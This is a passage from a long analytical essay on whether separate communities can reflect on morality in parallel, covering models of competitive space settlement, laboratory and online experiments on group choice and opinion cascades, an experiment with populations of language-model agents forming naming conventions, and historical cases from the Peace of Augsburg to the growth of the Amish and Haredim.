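Hanson studied how unregulated settlement would affect settlers long before he criticised the long reflection. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonies that grow at one star and then launch ships, called seeds, towards others. Colonists differ in what they want or change over time, nobody controls them, and the first to reach an empty star owns it. Hanson thought nobody could enforce any other rule on ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

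Suppose each colony at the frontier launches a million seeds, and a thousand survive to found new colonies. Some colonists can then launch earlier with fewer seeds, or aim for more distant stars and lose more seeds on the way. They still leave descendants, who are now ahead of everyone else. Others can overtake them in the same way. The process stops only when a colony's seeds leave one survivor on average, because colonists who gave up any more seeds for speed would die out. After many generations, everyone at the frontier does what keeps them there, regardless of what their ancestors wanted.

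Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would use their resources to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. A community of moral reflection at the frontier would either stop reflecting or lose its place there.

Hanson wanted to explain why we see no aliens, and his result describes a frontier far from its origin. He said he had neglected slower waves of settlers with different preferences, and he left property rights and cooperation among colonies to later research. In the cases he could solve, colonists don't leave their home system until its economy slows down, so the model doesn't imply a rush to launch today.

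In a 2026 online exchange, Wei Dai gave a much simpler example of the waste. Alice and Bob each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by spending part of what they own. If Alice spends *a* and Bob spends *b*, she wins a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the second galaxy, so she ends with

(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Each extra unit she spends gains her *b*/(*a* + *b*)², so she stops when this equals 1. Bob does the same, and both stop when each has spent 0.25. They have then used up half of what they owned, and they split the second galaxy just as they would have if neither had spent anything. Each ends with 0.75 galaxies instead of 1.

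The waste increases with the number of communities. If *n* equal communities share the first galaxy, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² on the contest. Together they waste (*n* − 1)/(2*n*) of the two galaxies, which is 25 per cent for two communities, 45 per cent for ten, and close to half for very large numbers. Each of the ten starts with 0.1 of a galaxy, spends 0.09, wins 0.1 and ends with 0.11. If they had agreed to share, each could have had 0.2. Having many communities may improve moral inquiry, but in this model it makes an uncontrolled race more wasteful.

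The size of the loss depends on how much extra spending improves a community's odds. In Dai's formula, doubling Alice's spending doubles the odds in her favour. If doubling it raised the odds by only 7 per cent, two communities would waste 2.5 per cent of the total and ten would waste 4.5 per cent. Some people who argued with Dai expected a weak effect like this, because ships can get close to the speed of light with relatively little energy, and after that more energy barely shortens the journey. Dai answered that a competitor could buy more ships, or warships, instead of more speed.

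Sandberg's calculations mostly support Dai's critics. He noted that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives selection many generations to work in, but ships could fly directly between very distant galaxies. He also found that powering the fastest feasible ships would take only a tiny fraction of the resources those ships could reach. His main exception was close to Dai's reply. When all ships travel at the same maximum speed, rivals may launch huge numbers of them, each hoping that one of its own arrives first.

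He still saw reasons for settlement to have rules. Using resources before the universe is much colder could make them worth 10^30 times less. Settlers will also eventually be too far away for anyone to coordinate, so ground rules that are bad when contact ends will stay bad.

### Values that favour growth itself

Alice and Bob would both be glad to stop racing, so their problem is making a reliable agreement. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a worse possibility, in which the winning traits are not the ones we value. He imagined a future in which people can copy their minds as software. Those who spend time on art, friendship or play might have fewer copies than those who only work. Others might hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules until nobody conscious was left. Each step could be voluntary and profitable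 for the person taking it.

Bostrom argued that if competition does favour such beings, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent this outcome. It could tax the activities that competition overrewards and support those it eliminates. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. The singleton could be a democratic world government, and Bostrom thought that even a shared moral code might do if it reliably maintained itself. But every version has to be strong enough to stop anyone from opting out, which makes it a guardian. If he is right, separate communities can survive for long only under the kind of power that parallel reflection was supposed to avoid.

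In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) separates this problem from wasteful racing. He uses "locusts" for agents whose values favour expanding and consuming resources as fast as possible. Someone who wants to fill the universe with paperclips would agree to stop a wasteful race, because the race uses up material that could become paperclips. Locusts would not agree, because they want to burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

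Suppose Bob has locust values in Dai's example. He spends his entire half-galaxy on the contest, since he has no other use for it. If Alice cares only about what she owns at the end, she does best to spend about 0.21 of a galaxy. She then wins 29 per cent of the second galaxy and ends with 0.59 of a galaxy. Bob wins the other 71 per cent and enters the next contest richer than she is, so he has no reason to accept an offer to share equally.

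A community can benefit from becoming more like locusts even if full locusts never exist. For example, missionaries may begin to value the number of new settlements more than the faith they were meant to spread, and the people running a company may forget what its profits were for. Carlsmith expects competition to favour such changes at every stage. He also thinks better values could be a handicap even without locusts, for example if they lead a community to care for frail human bodies or to pause and ask whether a profitable strategy causes suffering. But he doubts that competitors can be ranked from weakest to strongest. A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A, and then no one kind of community would displace all the others.

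He isn't certain that a future of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be intelligent, and they might be conscious. Still, he thinks the chance that such a world would be very bad is high enough to justify restricting competition, at least against locust values. He calls the necessary controls frightening, because a power that suppresses every dangerous new community could easily become totalitarian or stop all growth and learning. He compares such a power to Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

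### Can patient communities keep up?

One reply is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, under which a community with other goals can behave like a locust for as long as the race lasts. If Alice also spends her whole half-galaxy, she and Bob each get half of the second galaxy. She ends with 0.5 instead of 0.59, but she enters the next contest as his equal. The sacrifice is smaller relative to the prize when there is more to win. If the prize were a hundred galaxies, she would give up half a galaxy to get fifty. The number of galaxies anyone can reach is finite, so she can stop burning resources when there is little left to claim and use the rest for whatever she considers worthwhile.

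A colonizer who carries her purposes with her need not travel more slowly. Ships that can build colonies already have to carry vast stores of technical information, and instructions to await further orders would add very little. If the extra weight slowed a ship by one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than four days late after a journey of ten billion years, and chance differences between ships would matter far more.

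This reply is persuasive for communities that disagree only about how to use resources at the end, but much weaker for those that object to the race itself. The vegans might refuse to settle planets with animal life, and others might refuse to launch anything before they have finished deliberating. Such communities can't copy the winning strategy without giving up what makes them different. AI delegates could compete on behalf of slow deliberators, as Christiano proposed, but only within the limits their owners set.

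Another reply is that space may be defence-dominant. Sandberg pointed out that owners could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader nothing to gain. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space is defence-dominant at about 80 per cent, and guessed that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about this. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be easy to hit, for instance, and the threat of destruction wouldn't deter an invader who wanted something other than resources.

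Strong defences also protect only what a community already holds. If the farmers reach every galaxy before the vegans have left home, strong defences keep the vegans out permanently. They therefore help slow-growing communities only if the galaxies have first been divided fairly.

That makes it important to fix the shares early. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the kind of settlers who prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Enforcement would be very difficult once the ships had left. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) explained to Dai that the effort needed to catch ships that slip ahead grows roughly exponentially with their lead. If each year's lead doubled the effort, catching a ship after ten years would take about a thousand times as much as catching it at once.

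A local agreement may not be enough either. Ten communities that divide their own region peacefully would still have to worry about a neighbouring region that expands faster. Dai suggested that only the borders would then be under pressure for speed. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay unaffected for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure. Carlsmith faced a similar objection, that a civilisation that limits its own growth could lose to aliens that don't, though he suspects life is so rare that we may never meet any.

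### Could one community close off space?

For now every community is on Earth, so anyone who controlled access to space could decide who gets a share of it. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), a study for Forethought, estimates what this would cost. It distinguishes soft lock-out, which means raising rivals' costs, from hard lock-out, which means stopping them by force.

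A first mover could raise rivals' costs by filling the most useful orbits with data centres and claiming the best sites on the Moon. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would add $49 billion to $73 billion to the cost of a comparable presence in space. That would add 5 to 7 per cent to a project of about $1 trillion, which wouldn't be enough to deter a serious competitor.

Force could achieve more, because satellites armed with interceptors could destroy rockets as they rise from today's fixed launch sites. Such a system would cost an estimated $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford this and is already planning a similar system, Golden Dome, for missile defence. Rivals of the United States could respond by launching many rockets at once, attacking the satellites or threatening war on Earth. In the Forethought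 podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

Stone and colleagues give about a 10 per cent chance that space will reflect the balance of power on Earth. They give about 85 per cent to a large lead from which a well-resourced follower could still recover, and about 5 per cent to a lead that allows one actor to dominate everyone else. These figures are judgements about technologies that don't yet exist. On these estimates, a first mover is unlikely to shut everyone else out permanently.

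The condition "well-resourced" matters, because China might recover from a late start but a community of 50,000 vegans could not. Suppose that industry in space doubles every year because machines build more machines. If the vegans begin four years after the farmers with the same equipment, they will have a sixteenth as much industry, or about 6 per cent of the combined total, for as long as both keep doubling. Small communities that want to deliberate slowly would need a powerful ally or an agreement that reserved something for them.

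The same interceptors could enforce such an agreement by destroying any rocket that left before the communities had settled their shares. This would protect slow communities from fast ones, but whoever commanded the interceptors could also keep everyone else on Earth and take all the shares.

### What each remedy would need

The table compares three ways to keep fast communities from displacing slow ones.

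| Remedy | What it does | What enforcement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed endowments | Gives each community a share of resources that doesn't depend on its speed or later growth | A record of who owns what, and defence of places the owners haven't reached |
| Limits on expansion | Restricts launches, settlement or population growth | Inspection of every launch site, and possibly of families and computers |
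| Rules for splitting and multiplying | Stops a community from gaining shares or votes by dividing or copying itself | A register of communities and people, and a judge of who belongs in it |

Fixed endowments prevent a community from gaining power just by growing. If the farmers and the vegans each own half of the land and grow at the earlier rates, there will be 19 farmers for every vegan after a century, but the farmers will still own half of the land. The average vegan will have 19 times as much land as the average farmer. The farmers' children didn't choose to be born into a crowded community, and they could reasonably call the division unfair. A compromise might distribute half of the resources in equal fixed shares and half according to population, which would give the farmers about 72 per cent.

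Inequality would also make the right to leave harder to uphold. If one farmer in ten moved to the vegans' land, the newcomers would outnumber the vegans nearly two to one and could vote to bring back livestock. The vegans would have good reason to close their borders, and farmers who wanted to leave would then have one less place to go. If newcomers brought their share of their old community's endowment with them, their new neighbours would lose less by admitting them, but might still fear how they would vote.

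Limits on expansion need a much stronger guardian, because under first-come ownership a single secret launch could defeat them. Inspectors would have to check every place from which a ship could leave. Limits on population would be even more intrusive, because inspectors would have to monitor births or, for minds running on computers, the number of copies. Forethought's nightwatchman travels with the colonists, so it would not have to chase them, but it would have to remain stronger than they are.

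Even fixed endowments need a rule about who may claim one. If every community received an equal share, the farmers could split into nine villages and claim nine shares to the vegans' one. Making new communities divide their parent's share would prevent this, but dissenters who wanted to found a village would then depend on the parent to release part of its share, so they would need a right to take a portion with them. Software minds that can copy themselves raise the same problem on a larger scale. A mind that doubled its copies 33 times would have more than eight billion of them. If each received a new endowment, the fastest copier would soon own almost everything. Copying would bring no extra resources if copies had to share what their original owned, though some might end up with too little to run on.

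If space is defence-dominant, fixed endowments probably need the least supervision in the long run, because each community could guard its own share after arriving. Most of the enforcement would be needed before the first launch, when somebody would have to hold back the impatient until everyone had agreed. The agreement might still reward recklessness, because a community known for its caution could not credibly threaten to spend everything on the race if its offer were refused. In Dai's example, if Bob can convince Alice that he will do this, she does better to accept any offer above 0.59 galaxies than to compete, even though an equal division would give her 1.

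## Experiments with separated groups

The models of sorting, inquiry and growth all rest on assumptions about how people move, copy one another and change their minds. Experimenters can check some of these assumptions by putting volunteers into separate groups and comparing what the groups do. The volunteers usually spend a few hours at most on a question the experimenter chose.

### Do people move to better rules?

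Suppose twelve people can each join either of two communities. In both, every member receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the community's members. Everyone then gets another 20 tokens. In one community, members may spend these on rewarding or punishing one another, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the person punished.

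Without punishment, each person earns the most by contributing nothing. If all twelve are in one group and contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens back. If one of them keeps her 20 tokens, the pool pays everyone 29.3, so she has 49.3 and gains 17.3 by free riding. But if six of the others each spend one token on punishing her, she loses 18, which is more than she gained.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran this experiment in 2006 with 84 people in seven groups of twelve. Before each of the 30 rounds, people saw the average results so far in both communities and chose which one to be in. The averages in the table are from *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023), which reports them from the original data.

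| | With punishment | Without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Share of people, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Contribution, first round | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

At first, most people avoided the community with punishment, and those who joined it earned less, partly because punishing is expensive. As free riders began to contribute, its members earned more and others moved in. By the last round, its members were earning almost the maximum possible average of 52.

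Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of people chose punishment in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the earnings of the two communities did not differ significantly. People in the new experiments did not share the original group's initial dislike of punishment, but they too earned less under it at first. The final result therefore seems fairly reliable, at least among Europeans who volunteer for laboratory studies.

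This is good evidence for part of Nozick's case for filtering. People tried an arrangement, compared it with another and moved, and ordinary members enforced the rules without a central authority. But everyone wanted tokens and could see which community earned more. The vegans and the livestock farmers have no such shared measure for comparing their ways of life. Moving was also free, and because people could interact only through the experimenter's software, nobody could raid the other community or block movement between the two.

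Almost everyone also ended up in the same community within 30 rounds, without any conquest or difference in birth rates. That does no harm when everybody earns more under one set of rules, but it would have ended nearly all the trials in a moral inquiry meant to run many separate ones.

Punishment can enforce bad rules as well as good ones. If the farmers shunned anyone who questioned the slaughterhouse, they would soon seem to agree about it, whether or not they were right. Even in games like this one, some people punish those who contribute generously. In an experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr, this kind of punishment almost disappeared when judges made the decisions. Judges may therefore be better than neighbours at enforcing a rule that most members accept, but they would be less help to Hannah, who rejects the rule.

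### Do separate groups reach the same conclusions?

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Most of the participants came from a website for teenagers. Some chose songs without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 visitors, and the researchers ran the experiment twice.

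Songs that did well in one world often did much worse in another, although similar people were choosing from the same list. Hits were also bigger when people could see others' choices. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up at almost any rank.

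Choosing a political position takes more thought than choosing a song. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested whether political positions could still depend as much on chance. They recruited equal numbers of American Democrats and Republicans, 4,581 people in two experiments, and asked whether they agreed with statements on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of ten separate groups ("worlds"), people could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree. In the other two, they answered without seeing this.

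The parties hardly differed when people answered independently, but they divided clearly when people could see the parties' positions. These divisions varied from world to world. On 13 of the 20 issues in the first experiment, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, for instance, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the positions were reversed.

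The first ten people to respond had a strong influence on the rest. The gap between the parties among these ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. Communities of reflection may depend on their founders in a similar way. If the first few members of a vegan community happen to dislike private property, later members may come to see common ownership as part of respecting animals, although a person could easily believe in one and not the other.

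Macy and colleagues chose issues on which few people already had an opinion, so the results probably exaggerate how easily people abandon firm moral convictions. Influence was also weaker in their second experiment, in which people first picked an explanation for their party's position and tried to predict which party would agree more. The correlation with the first ten people fell to 0.42, and the views of people who answered independently became a better predictor. Thinking about reasons may have made people less likely to follow their party, but the second experiment also offered a prize for correct predictions, so it's unclear which change weakened the influence.

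### Can a community recover from a bad start?

An early accident matters much less if people eventually correct it. In a later music experiment with 12,207 people, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed new visitors the true popularity ranking in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A community's leaders could use the same method by claiming that nearly everyone already agrees with them.

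Other evidence is more encouraging. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed experiments in which information about other people's choices had at first strongly favoured worse options. In each, the better options gained popularity. He also ran a new experiment long enough for opinion to settle, and the better option eventually won every trial. Macy and colleagues looked for a similar recovery in their political worlds and found none, though they couldn't rule out a later one.

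These results are compatible if influence is stronger in some settings than in others. Suppose the members of a community choose one after another between two views about animals, and each knows only which view is ahead. When neither is ahead, a member has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better view. That chance rises to 65 per cent if the better view is ahead and falls to 45 per cent if it is behind. While the worse view leads, each new member therefore has a 55 per cent chance of choosing it, so its lead tends to grow. In the long run, the worse view stays ahead in about 24 per cent of communities.

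Now suppose that hearing which view is ahead changes a new member's chance of choosing the better view by only 3 percentage points. Even when the worse view leads, 52 per cent of new members choose the better one, so every community eventually recovers. A mistake becomes permanent only when the pressure to follow the majority outweighs the better view's appeal. Communities could reduce this pressure by having members write down their opinions before they hear anyone else's.

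### What agreement would prove

MacAskill would take a failure to converge as a reason to doubt that a correct moral view exists. The experiments suggest that this reason is weak. If ten separate communities each have a 76 per cent chance of settling on the better view, as in the example with strong influence, all ten reach the same view only about 6 per cent of the time, even though one view is better and people are more likely to choose it when they think for themselves.

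Agreement would be more informative. If the two views had equal appeal, all ten communities would agree only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Unanimity is therefore about 31 times as likely when one view has more appeal. The calculation can show that the agreement is no accident, but not that the view is correct, because a shared bias would also give a view more appeal.

The calculation counts each community as one judgement, however many members it has. Suppose each of the ten has a million members who have followed one another to the same opinion. An observer who treated them as ten million independent judgements would be far too confident, because there are only about ten. If all humanity deliberated together and people followed one another in this way, there would be only one. For someone who wants to learn from convergence, this is a better argument for parallel reflection than any argument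 about how fast separate groups find answers, but it holds only if the communities have not already copied one another.

### Talking among the like-minded

Communities that people join by choice will be more like-minded than the randomly formed groups in these experiments. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied discussion among people who already leaned the same way. They had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, with separate groups for people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

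Psychologists call this group polarization. It can happen even if everyone is honest and reasonable. Suppose six farmers each know three arguments for keeping livestock that none of the others know, and all six know the same single argument against it. After an open discussion, each knows eighteen arguments in favour and still only one against. Each has become more confident and has learned something true about what the others think, but nobody has heard how the vegans would have answered.

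Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative distortions*, distinguish polarization, in which a group's average opinion moves towards an extreme, from homogenization, in which its members' opinions become more alike. Either can happen without the other. If five people rate a practice at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10 and all move to 7, they have homogenized without polarizing. If each moves up by one point, they have polarized but differ as much as before. For a community of reflection, homogenization may be the greater danger, because it removes the dissenters who might notice a mistake.

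In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), the Finnish researchers Grönlund, Herne and Setälä got a different result. They surveyed people about immigration, invited those with clearly permissive or restrictive views, and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. People opposed to immigration became more tolerant in both kinds of group, and they learned roughly the same amount in each. The researchers concluded that the norms of deliberation can reduce the harm of talking only to like-minded people.

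The two experiments ran their discussions differently. In Colorado, the groups tried to agree on a joint answer without anyone leading the discussion. A group that has to agree on an answer has a reason to stop looking for problems. The Finnish groups had trained moderators and rules about giving reasons and respecting one another. A moderator can ask whether anyone sees a problem with a popular argument, and can invite a quiet member to speak.

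The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the country and the topics differed too. All the Finnish groups had moderators, so that experiment compared like-minded groups with mixed ones but did not test the effect of having rules. The Colorado experiment had no mixed groups, so its participants might have changed their minds in mixed company too. Some of the Finns may also have guessed that the organisers would prefer tolerant answers.

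A group can be right to move towards an extreme. One that moved from mild discomfort with slavery to demanding its abolition would count as polarized. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* that Finns whose views became more extreme did not differ in social background or in cognitive or emotional traits from those whose views became more moderate. They therefore objected to treating moderation as the sign of a good discussion.

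Even if moderators help, somebody has to appoint them. In Finland the researchers did, and they had no stake in keeping anyone in a group. In Hannah's community the elders would choose the moderator, who might stop the discussion as soon as Hannah mentioned the slaughterhouse. An outside authority could require independent moderators, but it would need access to every community's meetings. Communities that wanted to discover their own mistakes could adopt such rules voluntarily, but those most certain they are right would have the least interest in doing so.

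### Limited contact between groups

The models by Zollman and by Lazer and Friedman suggested that groups may search better when information travels slowly. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this idea with people. In 256 online games, groups of sixteen searched a hidden landscape for the best place to drill for oil. Each player could see the results of a few others, and the researchers varied who saw whose results so that news of a good site spread quickly in some groups and slowly in others. The groups in which news spread quickly did better, contrary to the models.

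Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found the opposite in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*. Their volunteers combined ingredients to make remedies for an imaginary virus. They could improve a remedy along different paths, and the best remedies combined discoveries from more than one path. When everyone in a group could see each other's work, they copied the most successful person and soon followed the same path. Groups divided into smaller teams with limited contact kept exploring more paths and found complex remedies that none of the fully connected groups produced.

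The difference probably comes mostly from the task. A player who sees a rich oil site needs only to copy it, so delay just costs money. Players can't find a remedy that combines two lines of work if everyone has abandoned one of them, or if the two teams never meet. Derex and Boyd's experiment therefore supports separate work followed by exchange, but not permanent isolation.

Some moral and political problems may resemble the remedies. Suppose the vegans learn how to feed a city without livestock, while the farmers learn how to hold a rural community together when its main occupation disappears. A society that wants to stop farming animals without ruining its villages would need both discoveries, and it might never have made the second if everyone had joined the vegans at the start. Other questions are more like drilling for oil. If one community shows that fish feel pain, the others gain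 nothing by taking fifty years to discover it themselves.

People in these experiments, as in the models, could see from a score when they had done well. The case for limited contact is therefore strongest for the practical parts of moral inquiry and much weaker for questions about what is valuable.

### Populations of language models

Researchers can now run similar experiments with AI agents, which are cheaper than volunteers and can play thousands of rounds. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli paired agents built on large language models and asked each to pick a name from a list. A pair earned points if both picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger population.

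The populations nevertheless settled on shared names. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference for them at the start. A large enough minority that always used a different name could also overturn the convention. As with Macy's result, we can't predict what the group will choose from what each individual would choose alone.

We can learn little about moral reflection from this experiment. All the names were equally good and the agents earned points only for matching, so they could not discover that their population had chosen the wrong name. A test of moral inquiry would have to reward something other than agreement, and the experimenters would then have to decide in advance what counts as a good moral answer.

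Using more capable models would solve neither this problem nor a second one, which is that all the agents in a population may be copies of one model, with the same training and therefore the same blind spots. If a thousand separate populations of such copies came to oppose eating meat, that might show only that the model leaned that way from the start. Reflection by communities that all relied on the same AI adviser would have a similar weakness, even if the communities never talked to one another.

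### From hours to generations

An experiment that measures opinions only before and after a single discussion cannot show how far a separate community would drift over decades, because that depends on how much of each shift lasts. Suppose one discussion among like-minded people moves their average opinion half a point toward one end of a ten-point scale, and they meet once a year. If every shift lasts, a community that starts in the middle reaches the extreme after ten meetings. If half of the accumulated shift fades between meetings, its average opinion never moves more than one point from where it began.

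Most people in a lasting community did not choose it. The volunteers, however, all grew up outside their groups and arrived with habits and opinions already formed. Hannah was taught in early childhood that people who leave are damned, and everyone she loves believes it. No ethics committee would let researchers reproduce that upbringing, and even if one did, the result would take fifteen years. For the same reason, experiments can't show whether children raised by the vegans would keep their parents' values or rebel against them.

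Leaving also had trivial consequences. A player in Gürerk's experiment who regretted her choice could return in the next round, having lost a few tokens, while a Hutterite who leaves may lose his home and every friend he has. Experimenters could charge people for moving and learn how sensitive they are to small fees, but they would learn much less about how someone decides whether to leave when she may never see her mother again.

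Over time, a community may also correct errors that look permanent in a short experiment. The people who made an accidental choice die, their grandchildren may have no reason to defend it, and a famine or a new invention may force everyone to reconsider. But by then the choice may have shaped schools, property and marriages, making it far harder to abandon than it was at the start, or than it would be for a laboratory group with no such institutions to change.

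## Evidence from communities that exist or have existed

Historical records cover several generations of a community, which is longer than any experiment can run. They describe communities with their own schools, property and marriages, some of them centuries old. But nobody assigned people to these communities at random, so it is often hard to tell why members stayed or why the rules lasted.

### Leaving under Augsburg and the millets

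In the first half of the sixteenth century, Catholics and Lutherans fought over the Holy Roman Empire, a union of largely self-governing German territories. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each prince decide the religion of his own territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and move elsewhere with their families after paying the customary sum for release from their obligations (University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555 [Excerpts]*).

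Many people could not use the right to emigrate that the Peace of Augsburg granted in 1555. According to German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*, serfs could leave only if their lords agreed, until the Peace of Westphalia gave them the right to emigrate in 1648. The Augsburg treaty also covered only Catholics and Lutherans. A Lutheran weaver in a Catholic territory could look for a territory with a Lutheran prince, but a Calvinist or an Anabaptist had no territory where the treaty protected his faith.

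The treaty forbade anyone in the Empire to attack anyone else over religion, and threatened violators with the penalties for breaking the imperial peace. It protected the right to leave much less strongly. One clause barred princes from protecting another prince's subjects against their own ruler. If a Catholic lord refused to release a Lutheran serf, the Lutheran prince next door could not lawfully help the serf. Ramsahoye traced this conflict between non-interference and exit to Westphalia, but it already existed a century earlier.

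The guardian also belonged to one of the parties. Ferdinand, who issued the treaty for his brother the emperor, was a Catholic. The two sides could not agree on what should happen when a Catholic bishop who ruled a territory became a Lutheran, so Ferdinand decreed that the bishop must give up his office and its income at once. This favoured Ferdinand's own church and heavily penalised such a ruler for changing his mind.

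The peace lasted until the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, according to RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555*. The Peace of Westphalia restored it and extended it to Calvinists. German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* describes the Augsburg peace as the basis of religious coexistence in the Empire until 1803. A guardian too weak to rule the princes therefore kept the arrangement going for 63 years but could not prevent a catastrophic war.

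In the Ottoman Empire, Orthodox Christians, Armenian Christians and Jews belonged to self-governing communities called millets. The millets had no separate territories, but they had their own courts for matters such as marriage, so two neighbours on one street could live under different family laws. Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), calls the system a federation of theocracies and describes it as tolerant between groups but not within them. The authorities of each community could restrict dissent, and it was a crime for Muslims to abandon Islam.

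A Christian or a Jew could leave his millet by converting to Islam, but a Muslim could not lawfully convert to Christianity or Judaism. One-way exit of this kind draws people into the dominant group, as Hannah's would if the vegans were the only community willing to take her. The millets lasted for centuries, so separate communities can evidently coexist for a long time even when their members have very little freedom to leave, but whatever kept the peace between the millets did not protect dissenters inside them.

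### How fast closed communities grow

Three religious groups provide the best modern evidence on growth. The Amish are Anabaptists who farm or run small businesses, travel by horse and buggy, and limit their use of technology. The Hutterites, the church in *Hofer v. Hofer*, live in colonies. Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, live mostly among themselves, accept the authority of their rabbis, and regard religious study as the highest occupation for men.

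The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates the number of Amish in North America and the share of their children who join the church. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, in *Amish fertility in the United States*, found just over six births per woman in two separate datasets. The Young Center has also used the Hutterites' 2024 directory to count their population, and Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports the results.

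Two Israeli institutes disagree about the number of Haredim in Israel. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) identifies Haredim with an algorithm that combines school, address and other government records. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives a higher figure. The table shows all these estimates, with doubling times calculated from the growth rates.

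| Group | Latest count | Growth per year | Doubling time | Births per woman | Share who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 421,200 (2026) | 3.1% since 2017 | 22 years | Just over 6 | 85% or more |
| Hutterites | 58,392 (2024) | 0.4–1.4% since 2009 | 48 years or more | 4.8 in 1990 | High, but below the 98% of the 1970s |
| Haredim (Regev and Miletzky) | 1.31 million (2025) | 3.45% | 20 years | 6.2 | 86.5% |
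| Haredim (Cahaner and Malach) | 1.45 million (2025) | 4.2% | 17 years | 6.5 | Not given |

The Hutterite growth rate is a range because the earlier study counted colonies rather than people, so the 2009 population is an estimate.

If Amish couples have six children on average and 85 per cent of them stay in the community, 5.1 children replace every two parents, and the population multiplies by about 2.55 each generation. With 28 years to a generation, it grows by roughly 3.4 per cent a year, close to the actual Amish growth rate since 2000. At this birth rate, two thirds of the children would have to leave before the population stopped growing.

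Departures slow the growth of the Haredi population only slightly. Regev and Miletzky estimate that births minus deaths add 3.85 per cent a year, and that net departures reduce this to 3.45 per cent. This loss of 0.4 per cent a year is far below the 3 per cent that would let the vegans overtake the livestock farmers. If these rates continued for forty years, the Haredi population would be about 14 per cent smaller than with no net departures. By the formula for shares, Haredim would still eventually make up about five sixths of Israeli Jews if birth rates never changed.

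### Have the projections held?

The main problem with projecting such growth is that birth rates change. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that strict religious groups would make up a rising share of the population in developed countries, because they have many children, most of whom stay in the group, while secular people have few. So far he has been right about the direction. The Amish population grew by 131 per cent between 2000 and 2025, according to Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025). The number of Haredim nearly doubled between 2009 and 2025, by Cahaner and Malach's count.

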